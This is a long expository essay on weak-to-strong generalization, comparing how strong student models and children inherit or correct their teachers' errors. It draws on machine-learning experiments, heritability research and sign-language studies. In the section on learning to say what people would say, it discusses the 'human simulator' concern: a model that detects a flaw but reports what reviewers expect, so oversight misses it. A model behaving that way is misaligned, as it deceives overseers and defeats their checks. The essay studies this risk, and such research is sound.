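A fall in accuracy usually means that a model has memorized examples it saw many times. These students had seen each example at most once, so they were not simply recalling particular labels. They appear to have learned first what the labels had in common with the correct answers, and then the kinds of mistakes the supervisor tended to make.

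Burns and colleagues estimated the damage by using the correct labels to find the best point to stop training. Stopping there would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on the preference data and 0.15 on the language tasks. A real supervisor doesn't have those labels, and on the language tasks, choosing the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels captured only about a third of the possible gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* attributes the problem to the training objective as well as the weak teacher.

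The high agreement between students and supervisors on all three kinds of task is further evidence of copying. The weakest results were on the preference data, where Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors had a PGR close to zero. The low preference scores may also have a cause other than copying. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining doesn't give a model a clear idea of which chat replies people prefer, which would have left the student less able to correct the labels.

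### Learning to say what people would say

Burns and colleagues connect error copying to a concern that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised in their work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned even when nobody can check its answers. The concern is that a model trained on people's judgments might become a *human simulator*, which answers with what it predicts a person would say, even if its own best prediction is different.

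Suppose reviewers label programs as safe or unsafe and always miss one kind of flaw. If a model correctly reports whether programs are safe, its answers will differ from the labels whenever that flaw appears, and training will penalize it. A human simulator, which predicts what the reviewers would say, will match every label, so training will favor it. It may detect the flaw and still call the program safe. The reviewers won't notice anything wrong, because they would have given the same answers.

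Becoming a human simulator requires predicting people well, and GPT-4 was not especially good at predicting the small models that supervised it. Burns and colleagues therefore tested an extreme case in which predicting the supervisor took no skill. They included the weak supervisor's answer in every prompt and asked the student what it thought. The student could match the training label just by repeating that answer.

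| Average PGR | Ordinary prompts | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

This is the best experimental evidence for the pessimistic view. The students still had whatever they had learned in pretraining, and the labels were no less accurate than before. Burns and colleagues had only made copying easier, and this removed nearly all of the improvement over the supervisor. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, but it helped little on average.

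The test is artificial, because a real student would not see its teacher's answer beside each question. But a model that could predict people almost perfectly would be in much the same position, since it could work out their answers itself.

### Demski's argument about very strong students

The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025) argues in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* that a strong enough student with enough data must copy its teacher. Demski treats the student as a Bayesian learner, which starts with many hypotheses about the labels and shifts its belief toward those that predict them best. Since the teacher produces the labels, the best predictor is an accurate model of the teacher, including its mistakes. If that model is among the student's starting hypotheses, the student will settle on it given enough labels.

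To explain why students ever beat their teachers, Demski compares them to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, so he learns roughly what he would have learned from a corrected copy. Likewise, the student improves on the teacher because it can't model the teacher's mistakes. Demski calls weak-to-strong generalization "a happy byproduct of (failed) optimization for mimicry", and expects it to disappear once the student is strong enough to mimic the teacher successfully.

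A student may need to be far stronger than its teacher before it can copy reliably. Demski gives the example of a teacher that can't decide whether a coin always lands heads or always lands tails. If the teacher picks one of these ideas at random for each label, the labels will look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that has both of the teacher's ideas but lacks the idea of a fair coin could not reproduce them. For a similar reason, a computer that imitates an old games console has to be much more powerful than the console.

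Demski also mentions that human students often learn to "guess the teacher's password" and don't seem to need a huge advantage over the teacher to do it. This is an impression, with no studies cited, and Demski warns that it is risky to draw conclusions about machine learning from people. Password-guessing also differs from overimitation as Lyons and colleagues explain it, in which children believe the useless step matters. A human simulator is more like a password-guesser, who may have no opinion about whether the answer is true.

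Demski's argument depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the student, so the finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors may not contradict it. Burns and colleagues used fairly limited data when they compared students of different sizes. Within a single training run on the chat-preference task, more data led to more copying, mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor. In Demski's coin example, students can also grow a great deal without becoming able to copy.

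That flexibility makes the argument hard to test. If a student doesn't copy its teacher, a defender of the argument can say the student is not yet strong enough, and Demski gives no estimate of when copying should take over. The experiment with the answer in the prompt suggests that how easily a student can predict its teacher is a more useful measure than the student's size. Future models will have had far more practice at predicting people than GPT-4 had at predicting small models, so the reassuring trend with size may not hold when people are the teachers. It may not hold for AI teachers either if the student's pretraining text includes a lot of their output, because Demski expects mimicry to be easy in that case.

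### Limiting the teacher's influence

Demski's proposed remedy is to treat each weak label as a hint. An ordinary Bayesian update on a label accepts it as certainly true. A softer update might only double the odds that it is true, for instance from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises the probability from 67% to 80%. Softer updates alone would only delay the copying, because enough small updates add up to a large one. Demski therefore also wants to limit the labels' total influence, so that each new label counts for much less as their number grows.

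To illustrate the limit with invented figures, suppose a student starts out favoring "give the correct answer" over "give the teacher's answer" at odds of 1,000 to 1, and each mistaken label doubles the odds of the second rule relative to the first. After ten mistaken labels, the student slightly favors copying. But if all the labels together can shift the odds by at most a factor of four, the student still favors the correct answer by at least 250 to 1, however many labels it sees.

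The limit restricts good labels just as much as bad ones. A student that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the correct rule would hardly move toward it, even if every label were right, so the remedy depends on the student starting with mostly sound ideas. Stopping training early is a crude version of the same remedy and also depends on those starting ideas.

Demski says the mathematical details are rushed and does not specify how to measure a label's influence. The proposal also gives no additional reason to hope that a student could exceed human performance or handle situations unlike those in its training.

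## The case that human inheritance says little about trained models

Optimists and pessimists both use children as evidence about models. Sceptics object that a child and its teacher have the same kind of body and brain and much the same drives, so a lesson only has to adjust a nature they already share. A model shares none of this with the people who train it. If the difference matters as much as sceptics think, the infants who completed an adult's failed attempts and the children who copied useless steps are of little help in predicting what a strong student model will do.

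### Raising an AI like a child

Sceptics have mostly made this argument about values, in reply to people who suggest raising an AI as parents raise a child. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* (2022, revised 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that people occasionally raise a wolf or a chimpanzee in a human family from birth, with affection and firm limits, and that these stories often end in terrible injuries. A rock would not pick up human values from a loving family either. Byrnes concludes that an AI would need suitable innate social instincts as well as suitable experience.

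Byrnes also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that children respond well to kind parents because natural selection gave them that response. He argued that designers would have to build the same response into an AI, and that an AI that only wants to make paperclips would still only want to make paperclips after a loving childhood. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), likewise rejects the idea that "a little kindness and a few lectures about the golden rule" would give an AI human morality.

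In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes illustrates what social instincts contribute with the example of watching a man called Ahmed wait in a queue and get ice cream. Someone without those instincts learns that queueing is possible and leads to ice cream, and will join the queue only if she already wants some. Most people also want to fit in and be like those they admire, so watching Ahmed can change what they want as well as what they know. If Byrnes is right, a child takes an elder's conduct partly as a guide to what to care about, while an AI without these instincts would treat it as just another fact about the world.

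Byrnes is mainly discussing future AI that would learn and choose as brains do. Language models learn differently, and Byrnes accepts that the argument applies less well to them.

### What twin and adoption studies found

To show that innate dispositions can outlast an upbringing, Byrnes turns to research on twins and adopted children, which he reviews in *Heritability* (2025). Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. Researchers measure a trait in many pairs and calculate how strongly each kind of twin correlates. In the simplest analysis, they then divide the variation between people into three parts:

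genes = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

shared home = 2 × fraternal-twin correlation − identical-twin correlation

everything else = 1 − identical-twin correlation

Suppose anxiety scores correlate at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins. By the formulas, genes account for 50% of the variation, the shared home for none, and everything else for 50%, including luck, biological chance and errors in the test. These figures are invented, but Byrnes reports that studies of adults in rich countries typically find about this split. Adoption studies support it, finding that adoptive siblings grow up to be little more alike than two strangers, and that biological siblings raised apart are about as similar as those raised together.

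Some outcomes are exceptions, according to the studies Byrnes cites:

| Adult outcome | Effect of growing up in the same home |
|---|---|
| Personality | Close to zero |
| Overall political outlook, liberal or conservative | Weak |
| Political party | Strong |
| Religious affiliation | Strong |
| Going to college | About as large as the effect of genes |

Byrnes explains the weak effects of parenting in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023). Parents can praise a child a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not even enjoy it. But a defiant child may get a small thrill from defiant thoughts thousands of times a day. After leaving home, people try new places, jobs and friends, and gradually settle into whatever suits their inner rewards.

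This evidence supports the sceptics less directly than it appears to. Heritability measures differences between people. Genes give people two arms, yet the number of arms has low heritability, because most people with a different number lost an arm in an accident. An instinct that everyone had would not show up in a twin study, so these studies can't measure the common human nature that the sceptics' argument relies on. The studies also compare fairly ordinary homes, and Byrnes expects extreme neglect to have lasting effects.

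The size of the genetic effect is also in dispute. In the discussion of *Heritability*, Byrnes quotes the behavior geneticist Eric Turkheimer, who writes that estimates made directly from DNA are closer to 0.1 than to 0.5, and for personality closer to 0.01. Byrnes thinks that personality depends heavily on combinations of genes, which these methods miss because they add up the effects of single variants. Such combinations also distort the twin formulas and can make the estimated effect of the home negative, so the adoption studies are better evidence than the twin studies that homes have little effect.

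The exceptions, religious faith and party affiliation, matter most for comparing heirs with models. Families often pass these on deliberately, and upbringing has a large effect on them. The twin evidence therefore gives little reason to ignore human cases in which elders taught particular beliefs, but more reason to be careful with resemblances in temperament, which a parent may have passed on without teaching anything.

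Trainers also have more direct control than parents, because fine-tuning changes the student's parameters after every batch of labels, while a parent can't directly reward a child for having the right thought. This suggests, though Byrnes does not say so, that the comparison with human families may lead people to underestimate how much a model takes from its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes.

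### Why behavior alone can't separate aims from mistakes

To do what its teacher meant, a learner must work out which of the teacher's actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation alone is enough to identify them.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as having a reward function, which scores everything the person might do by how much they want it, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer the reward function and the planner from them. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

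Here is a small invented example. A grandfather teaches his granddaughter a card game by playing ten hands in front of her. In eight hands he plays the winning card. In the other two, the only ones involving hearts, he plays a losing card. She could explain this in at least three ways:

| What he wants | Eight ordinary hands, which he wins | Two hands with hearts, which he loses |
|---|---|---|
| To win | He plays correctly | He makes mistakes |
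| To lose | He makes mistakes | He plays correctly |
| To play exactly as he does | He plays correctly | He plays correctly |

All three explanations fit all ten hands and make the same predictions about future hands, so watching him play more won't help her choose between them. The first two rows illustrate a general result. If we reverse everything a person wants and also assume they act as if they wanted the opposite, the two reversals cancel out and the predicted actions stay the same.

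Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing an explanation takes only a few extra instructions, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original. The explanation in the third row is among the simplest possible, because a program can build it from the list of actions with hardly any extra code.

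The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this but don't prove it. One of their examples is a study in which irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to explain why this influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

People still judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behavior, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. One such assumption could be that other people are built like oneself. This guess goes beyond the paper, but it fits Meltzoff's finding that 18-month-olds completed a woman's failed attempts far more often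 than a machine's. The granddaughter enjoys winning and assumes her grandfather does too, but a learner with a different nature might not make that assumption.

In the card example, assuming that the teacher is usually competent rules out the idea that he wants to lose, since he would then be wrong in eight hands out of ten. But the same assumption favors the third explanation most, because under that explanation he makes no mistakes. A learner who accepts it will copy his errors with hearts. To recover the grandfather's intent, she must already have the idea of winning and think he is more likely to be trying to win than following a rule with an odd exception for one suit.

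The strong students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues must have had something comparable, most likely from pretraining, because they often gave the right answer where their supervisor was wrong. The proof therefore does not rule out machines recovering intent, provided that something besides the labels indicates what was intended.

### How the experiments differ from the future case

Sceptics can also question how well the experiments model people supervising far more capable systems. Burns and colleagues name two important differences, both of which may have made their results look too good.

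"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the term *imitation saliency* for how readily a student can imitate its supervisor. GPT-4, the student in its experiments, had little practice imitating small models. Future models will have had a lot of practice imitating people, so they may be more likely to predict what a person would say instead of answering from what they know.

The second is *pretraining leakage*, meaning that the student models may have already seen questions like those in the tests during pretraining. People can't write down answers to problems beyond human ability, so a future model would have to learn to solve them in another way, such as through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suspect that knowledge gained this way may be harder to draw out. They expect that leakage helped prompting more than fine-tuning, but had not tested this.

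The experiment with the DINO image models only partly addresses the worry about leakage, because people are good at recognizing what is in a photograph, while the hard future cases are ones people can't judge.

Both differences make the machine experiments a weaker guide to future models, but they don't weaken the human evidence in the same way. A child spends years learning to predict its parents, and a mathematician who surpasses her teacher often does so with ideas she could not have read anywhere. A human heir may therefore resemble a future model more closely than GPT-4 did in these two respects. Burns and colleagues do not make this comparison, and a sceptic could answer that two similarities don't make up for an entirely different way of learning.

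### What models may absorb from human writing

Pretraining on human writing gives a language model something in common with people. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), points out that models have to learn very early what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not make early humans want genetic fitness as such because they had no concept of it. A model already has the concept of honesty when developers start training it to be honest, so the concept is more likely to end up guiding what the model does.

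Carlsmith adds that fairly basic training has produced good behavior that carries over reasonably well to new situations. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), he complains that people treat a chatbot's strange outbursts as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat their absence as evidence that it is easier.

Carlsmith is still unsure how human-like models are. A model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, and he finds it plausible that current models' motives would look very strange if researchers understood them fully. He argues that strange motives may be safe enough anyway. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, yet people can rely on them for many purposes. An AI that follows instructions needs to turn down opportunities to act against people in the situations it actually meets, but it doesn't need to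 do so for human reasons.

This addresses the worry about safety better than it addresses the sceptics' objection. A student model could reach the intended answer by a method no person would use, and that would still count as intent recovery. But studies of children would then be little help in predicting where the method might fail.

Byrnes accepts much of the argument from pretraining. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, people imitate someone they watch only if they want to, whereas a language model in pretraining learns to produce what people would write without needing that motive. It acquires human-like habits and desires in the process. Byrnes roughly guesses that this process explains 99% of current models' skillful output. He expects the human influence to shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task however it is achieved.

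Others read the evidence on reinforcement learning differently. *Alignment will happen by default* argues that models have only got better at following developers' intent as developers have used more of it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls it increasingly unlikely that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model, but raises concerns about reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gaining resources and power. If Byrnes is right, children will become a poorer guide to models as training methods change.

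Pretraining on human writing may help a model recover what people intend, but it also makes their mistakes easier to imitate.

Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think human development is useful evidence because people's values are less innate than sceptics suppose. According to their *shard theory*, genes provide only crude rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food, and values are habits of thought that develop from those rewards through experience, each active in particular situations. If this is right, children and models both acquire values by learning from simple signals, and children are the best-studied example of what such learning produces.

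*The heritability of human values* argues that genes influence people's values too much for shard theory to be correct, but one reader replied that heritability figures can't support that conclusion. Byrnes's argument in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* supports the reply. People could learn all their values and still inherit differences in what they find rewarding, which would lead them to learn different things. Twin studies are therefore compatible with shard theory. Byrnes still thinks the inborn rewards matter a great deal, and that nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent of the social ones for an AI.

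In *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023), Viteri goes further than Turner and Pope, arguing that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware and the learning algorithm. Byrnes objected in the comments that a family is not training data until someone specifies how to turn each situation into a reward or a penalty. The reply was that the AI could simply predict what comes next, as language models do. An upbringing would then be more like pretraining than like a set of labels.

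### When the teacher is another AI

The argument from shared nature is strongest when people teach machines. It is much weaker when one model teaches the next, because the two may have similar designs, pretraining text and fine-tuning. If people can separate aims from mistakes because they share assumptions about each other, two closely related models might be able to do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss this case.

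*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds that the first such teacher, an AI about as capable as its developers, might begin by building a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust. Its developers would have just solved much the same problem, so the AI could reuse their method.

A close relationship between teacher and student models also has drawbacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* traced a student's improvement to the two models knowing different things, and closely related models differ less in what they know. A successor might understand its teacher perfectly and share all its blind spots. It would also be good at recovering aims that the developers never wanted the teacher to have. People still have to train the first model in the chain, so the sceptics' argument applies in full to that step.

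### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute between optimists, pessimists and sceptics depends on six questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Do the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern? A learner can reproduce mistakes on new questions only if it can predict them.
- What does the learner bring to the lesson? Optimists think that children and pretrained models both start with ideas that favor the right answer. Sceptics think that their starting points are too different to compare.
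- Can the learner check the teacher against the world? If it can, it may correct mistakes that it would otherwise copy.
- Can anyone check values in that way? A wrong answer in arithmetic eventually causes trouble, but it is less clear what would expose a wrong value.
- Does a learner that understands what its teacher meant go on to act on it? Carlsmith and Byrnes both distinguish knowing a value from having it.
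- How much more capable is the learner than the teacher? Larger students copied fewer errors in the experiments, but Demski expects copying to return once students are strong enough.

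## Whether the elder's errors are consistent

To repeat a teacher's mistake in a new case, a learner has to predict when the teacher would make it, which is possible only if the errors are consistent. A child can easily pick up the rule if a parent always uses the wrong word ending after a number, but can't predict the errors of a parent who confuses two endings at random. Simon, the deaf boy who came to sign better than his parents, saw both consistent and inconsistent errors at home and responded to them very differently.

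### What Simon corrected and what he copied

Simon had no fluent signers to learn from. A hearing child whose parents speak a language badly usually meets native speakers outside the home. But only 5–10% of deaf signers are native users of American Sign Language (Newport, 2016, *Statistical language learning*), so many deaf children learn it only from parents who took it up late.

In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport tested Simon on ASL verbs of motion. Each of these signs combines several *morphemes*, or units of meaning. For instance, the hand's movement shows how an object moves, and the hand's shape shows what kind of object it is. Simon's parents produced the right morpheme about 70–75% of the time, and Simon almost 90%. On the morphemes for motion and location, he scored about 20 points higher than his parents and about as high as the children of native signers,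 so his PGR on these was close to 1.

His results for handshapes were more mixed. The mathematicians Yelena Mandelshtam and Natalia Komarova examined them in a 2014 paper also called *When learners surpass their models*.

| | Parents' average | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong handshape for a vehicle | 57% | 73% |
| Correct handshape for a plane | 28% | 67% |
| Correct handshapes for a second object in the scene | 40% | 59% |

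For vehicles, the parents' most common handshape was wrong, and Simon used it even more often than they did, which made him more consistent than his parents but further from correct ASL. For planes, he mostly used the correct handshape, although his parents rarely did. Mandelshtam and Komarova suggest that the parents used several wrong handshapes for planes, each rarer than the correct one. If so, in both cases Simon adopted the form he saw most.

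Singleton and Newport had other explanations for Simon's weaker handshapes. Handshapes that describe an object's size and shape combine several morphemes, so small weaknesses in each add up. A child who gets each of three parts right 90% of the time gets the whole handshape right only 73% of the time. Simon may also have performed at seven like a younger child of native signers because it takes longer to learn from inconsistent signing.

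### Evidence from other deaf children

One child can't show how common this ability is. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, describe research by Ross on deaf children of hearing parents. Such parents tend to sign even less consistently than Simon's did, but these children, too, signed much more regularly than the people they learned from. Ross worked with Newport, so the two findings are not fully independent. Young signers in Nicaragua have also consistently used devices that older signers used inconsistently.

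*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes Simon's signing as much more consistent than his parents' but different from ASL in some respects. He would look like a better learner if judged against his parents' most frequent forms than if judged against ASL.

Children who can regularize inconsistent grammar also need someone to show them the signs. Boston University's Deaf Center reports on a study of more than 230 deaf children in the United States and Canada. Children with hearing caregivers, who were mostly novice signers, had smaller ASL vocabularies than children with deaf caregivers who signed, though late exposure to signing may account for some of the difference.

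### Teaching people an inconsistent language

Researchers can't control how often a parent makes each mistake, so Hudson Kam and Newport invented small languages whose inconsistencies they could control. In one experiment, 40 university students learned a 51-word language over six sessions of just under half an hour. They watched short scenes and heard a sentence about each one, with no explanation of the grammar. Everything in the language was regular except the determiners, small words like "the" that came after nouns. Determiners followed 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the nouns, depending on the group, and nothing in a sentence showed whether one would appear.

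The students then had to complete new sentences. Each group used determiners about as often as it had heard them. A group average could hide students who had adopted opposite rules, so Hudson Kam and Newport also checked individuals. Only six of the 37 who took this test used determiners almost always or almost never. The more sentences without determiners the students had heard, the more acceptable they found such sentences. They learned the regular parts of the language well, averaging nearly 15 out of 16 on a separate grammar test.

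In a second experiment, eight adults and 15 children averaging about six years old learned a simpler language of 17 words. The adults again reproduced the inconsistency, while many of the children made the language regular. But the children invented some of the patterns they used, and Newport cautions that children in these experiments don't always settle on the most common form.

Newport also describes a later experiment in which every noun took one of two determiners, *ka* 67% of the time and *po* 33%, again unpredictably. Adults reproduced these proportions very closely. Children aged five and six used *ka* about 90% of the time, and older children fell between them and the adults. Turning a teacher's variable usage into something close to a rule is called *regularizing*.

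The children had not simply failed to learn the rarer word, since children in other experiments learned both determiners when each had its own predictable context. A parent's mistakes can also have a predictable context. Suppose *ka* is correct and a parent wrongly says *po* a third of the time. If the parent does this at random, a five-year-old will probably drop most of the mistakes. If the parent makes just as many mistakes but says *po* only after the names of animals, the child will probably learn to do the same.

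Psychologists disagree about why young children regularize more than adults. A common explanation is that children's memories are too limited to keep track of the variation. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* casts doubt on this, because in other research such limits did not necessarily increase regularizing. If children do regularize because their memories are limited, a strong student model that can track the variation may behave more like the adults, whose more accurate learning preserved more of the inconsistency.

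Even adults regularize in some circumstances, and they seem more willing to ignore exceptions when those exceptions are scattered. Hudson Kam and Newport review older experiments in which people guessed which of several lights would flash next. When one light flashed 70% of the time and another 30%, adults soon guessed the first about 70% of the time. When the remaining 30% was split between two lights, they guessed the common light more than 70% of the time. In a similar experiment, half the adults chose the most common option at least 90% of the time.

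Learners do not always copy a consistent teacher, either. In *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development*, adults and children learned a language with a consistent but unusual word order. Adjectives came after the noun and numbers before it, for example, whereas most languages put both on the same side. Adults reproduced this order perfectly, but children typically moved both kinds of word to the same side. The children were as likely to put the noun first as last, so they were not just imposing English word order. *With or Without a System* adds that learners are more likely to regularize toward a teacher's most common word order when they already prefer that order. A learner's preferences can therefore override even a perfectly consistent teacher, whether or not the teacher is right.

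### Why regularizing helps only if the teacher is usually right

In the language experiments, the researchers made up both *ka* and *po*, so neither was a mistake. Outside the laboratory, one form is usually correct, and a child who uses the teacher's most common form even more often than the teacher does will improve on the teacher only if that form is correct.

Mandelshtam and Komarova proved a version of this for a very simple learner. To see how it works, imagine a learner that keeps a score from 0 to 10 for *ka*. It raises the score by one whenever it hears *ka* and lowers it by one whenever it hears *po*, without going above 10 or below 0. When it speaks, a score of 7 gives it a 70% chance of saying *ka*. If the teacher says *ka* two-thirds of the time, the score rises more often than it falls and spends most of its time near the top. In the long run, the learner's rate of saying *ka*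 is:

rate = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)]

Here L is the number of steps on the scale, and λ is how many times as often the teacher says *ka* as *po*. With 10 steps and a λ of 2, the rate is 1 + 0.1 × (11/2047 − 1), or about 90%. With a single step, the learner repeats the last word it heard and says *ka* 67% of the time. These figures match the children and the adults in the experiment, but only because these numbers of steps fit the results, so the match doesn't show that people learn this way.

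The same calculation shows what happens when the teacher is usually wrong:

| How often the teacher uses the correct form | Learner who matches the teacher | Learner who regularizes, with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 33% | 33% | 10% |

Regularizing raises a learner's accuracy from 67% to 90% in the first row and lowers it from 33% to 10% in the last. The learner does the same thing in both cases and cannot tell from the teacher's speech alone which case it is in. Simon's handshape for vehicles resembles the last row.

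With only two forms, the correct one must make up more than half of the teacher's usage for the learner to favor it. With three or more, it only has to be the most common. In simulations, the learner favored a form that the teacher used 40% of the time over two others used 35% and 25%. This is how Simon could learn the correct handshape for a plane from parents who used it only 28% of the time. A teacher who makes many different mistakes can therefore be a better source than one who is right more often but always makes the same mistake.

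A learner with a finer scale regularizes more strongly but takes longer to settle, and longer still when the teacher is less consistent. This would fit the suggestion that Simon was only behind on handshapes. Mandelshtam and Komarova acknowledge that their model fits his overall scores only roughly. The model is mainly useful for showing that a learner can surpass its teacher without any inborn knowledge of grammar.

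### Labels with equally many mistakes

Strong students in machine-learning experiments face a harder version of this problem. Simon saw his parents make the same sign again and again, so he could notice which form was most common. A weak supervisor usually labels each question only once, so its student has to combine the labels of many different questions that it treats as similar. The supervisor therefore needs to be right more often than wrong within each group, which a good overall score doesn't guarantee.

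Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of mistakes matters by controlling it directly. They recorded the internal signals of a GPT-4-family model as it processed science questions, then trained linear probes to judge answers from those signals. The supervisor's probe could use only some of the signals, while the student's could use all of them, so the student could always reproduce the supervisor's answers by ignoring the extra signals. For comparison, they made a second set of labels by randomly flipping enough correct labels to match the supervisor's accuracy.

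| Mistakes in the labels | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| All predictable from the signals | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Random | Much more accurate than the labels |
| Predictable mistakes with random ones added | Nearly as accurate as the supervisor was before the random mistakes |

The last test combined the two kinds of error. Burns and colleagues took a supervisor that was right about 80% of the time and flipped some of its labels at random. The student removed most of the effect of the random flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, much as a child drops an unpredictable *po* but learns a predictable one.

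Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned language models, the students, on sets of labels with the same number of mistakes. The mistakes were random in one set, on the longest questions in another, and on questions a small model had got wrong in a third. The students' performance varied widely. Students trained on random mistakes often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on the small model's mistakes often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. Students learned the mistakes on the longest questions much sooner.

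Errors that depend on a question's length are especially damaging because a student can learn to reproduce them. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 yes-or-no questions and gets the 20 longest wrong. A student that answers every question correctly will match 80 labels, but one that answers the short questions correctly and the long ones incorrectly will match all 100. Training rewards matching, so it favors the second strategy, which is easy to learn because length is easy to detect. If the 20 mistakes were random, no such strategy would exist. The student might memorize the wrong labels, but this would not help it predict the supervisor's mistakes on new questions.

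The supervisor in this example is right 80% of the time overall but always wrong on long questions. A student that groups questions by length would regularize to the right answers on short questions and the wrong answers on long ones. More labels of the same kind would only make it more confident in both.

Whether a teacher's mistakes are predictable also depends on the student. A larger model could detect, for example, that the teacher misreads double negatives, while a smaller model might find no pattern in the same labels. Mistakes that seem inconsistent to a student can therefore become predictable as the student grows more capable, even if the teacher doesn't change.

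With the confidence loss, the student copied fewer of the small model's mistakes, but the loss would reinforce a mistake about long questions if the student's own predictions on them were also wrong.

### Shortcuts learned from lopsided examples

Teachers can pick up predictable mistakes from their training examples. A model that has seen cows mainly in pastures and camels mainly in deserts may judge by the background and call a cow in a desert a camel. The link between animal and background is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training examples but isn't what makes an answer correct. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies whether a strong student can still surpass a teacher that has learned from such examples.

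The answer depends on how common atypical pictures, such as cows in deserts, are at each stage. The teacher first learns from a set of correctly labeled pictures. It then labels a different set, and the student learns from those labels. Liu and colleagues worked out the errors mathematically for a simplified task in which the models predict a number. When the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the extra error that comes from the background is proportional to:

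- for the teacher, (share of atypical pictures in the test − share in the teacher's set)²
- for the student, (share in the student's set − share in the teacher's set)²

Suppose atypical pictures make up 50% of the test and 40% of the teacher's set. The teacher's extra error is then 0.1², or 0.01. The student's extra error is zero if its set also contains 40%, but rises to 0.3², or 0.09, if its set contains only 10%. That is nine times the teacher's. The student may still do better overall, because ordinary noise in the teacher's labels affects it less. But if typical and atypical pictures differ enough, the student will do worse than its teacher, however many examples it sees.

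This happens because a teacher's average judgment is most accurate when the mix of cases resembles the one it learned from. A student that ignores the background learns roughly that average, so it inherits the least error when it trains on a similar mix. A different mix gives more weight to cases where the teacher errs in a particular direction, and additional labels repeat that error.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with five pretrained image models and four sets of pictures. In one set, the type of bird was linked to the background, and in another, age was linked to gender. Atypical pictures made up 5% or less of the original training data in every set. When a teacher had learned from balanced data, its student improved on it more as the student's own data became more balanced. When a teacher had learned from the original data, its student improved on it if the student's data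 was equally unbalanced, but the improvement shrank as the student's data became more balanced. Giving the student a more balanced sample therefore didn't make up for the teacher's bias, because the teacher was labeling more of the pictures it handled least well.

Their remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the examples on which it is most confident after the first round. It still learns from the teacher's labels, but with a different measure of error. Ordinary cross-entropy penalizes a student very heavily for being sure that a label is wrong, which puts great pressure on it to accept the teacher's worst mistakes. The replacement reduces that pressure:

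loss = (1 − p^q) ÷ q

Here p is the probability the student gives the teacher's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q at 0.7, for example, the penalty when p is 1% is about 2.5 times the penalty when p is 50%. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the first penalty is about 6.6 times the second.

Selecting confident examples for the student raised average accuracy in 67 of the 70 combinations of models, pictures and training mixtures that Liu and colleagues tried. The average relative improvement ranged from about 4% to 12% across the four sets of pictures. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the atypical pictures. Where the teacher had learned from lopsided data, the confident examples included fewer atypical ones, so selecting them brought the student's data closer to the teacher's. The student partly avoided the teacher's mistakes because it trained on fewer of the cases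 where the teacher made them.

People may have similar problems, although Liu and colleagues don't discuss them. A doctor who has spent a career treating elderly patients may have habits that work well for them but poorly for children. A trainee who watches the doctor mostly with elderly patients will usually see good judgment. If the trainee learns from the doctor on a children's ward instead, the same habits will produce many more mistakes, and the trainee will see a pattern in them.

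### The mistakes people make when work is beyond them

Burns and colleagues warn that random mistakes make weak-to-strong learning look easy and may have little relevance to people supervising superhuman models. They recommend studying the structure of human errors and suggest experiments in which people label questions outside their expertise.

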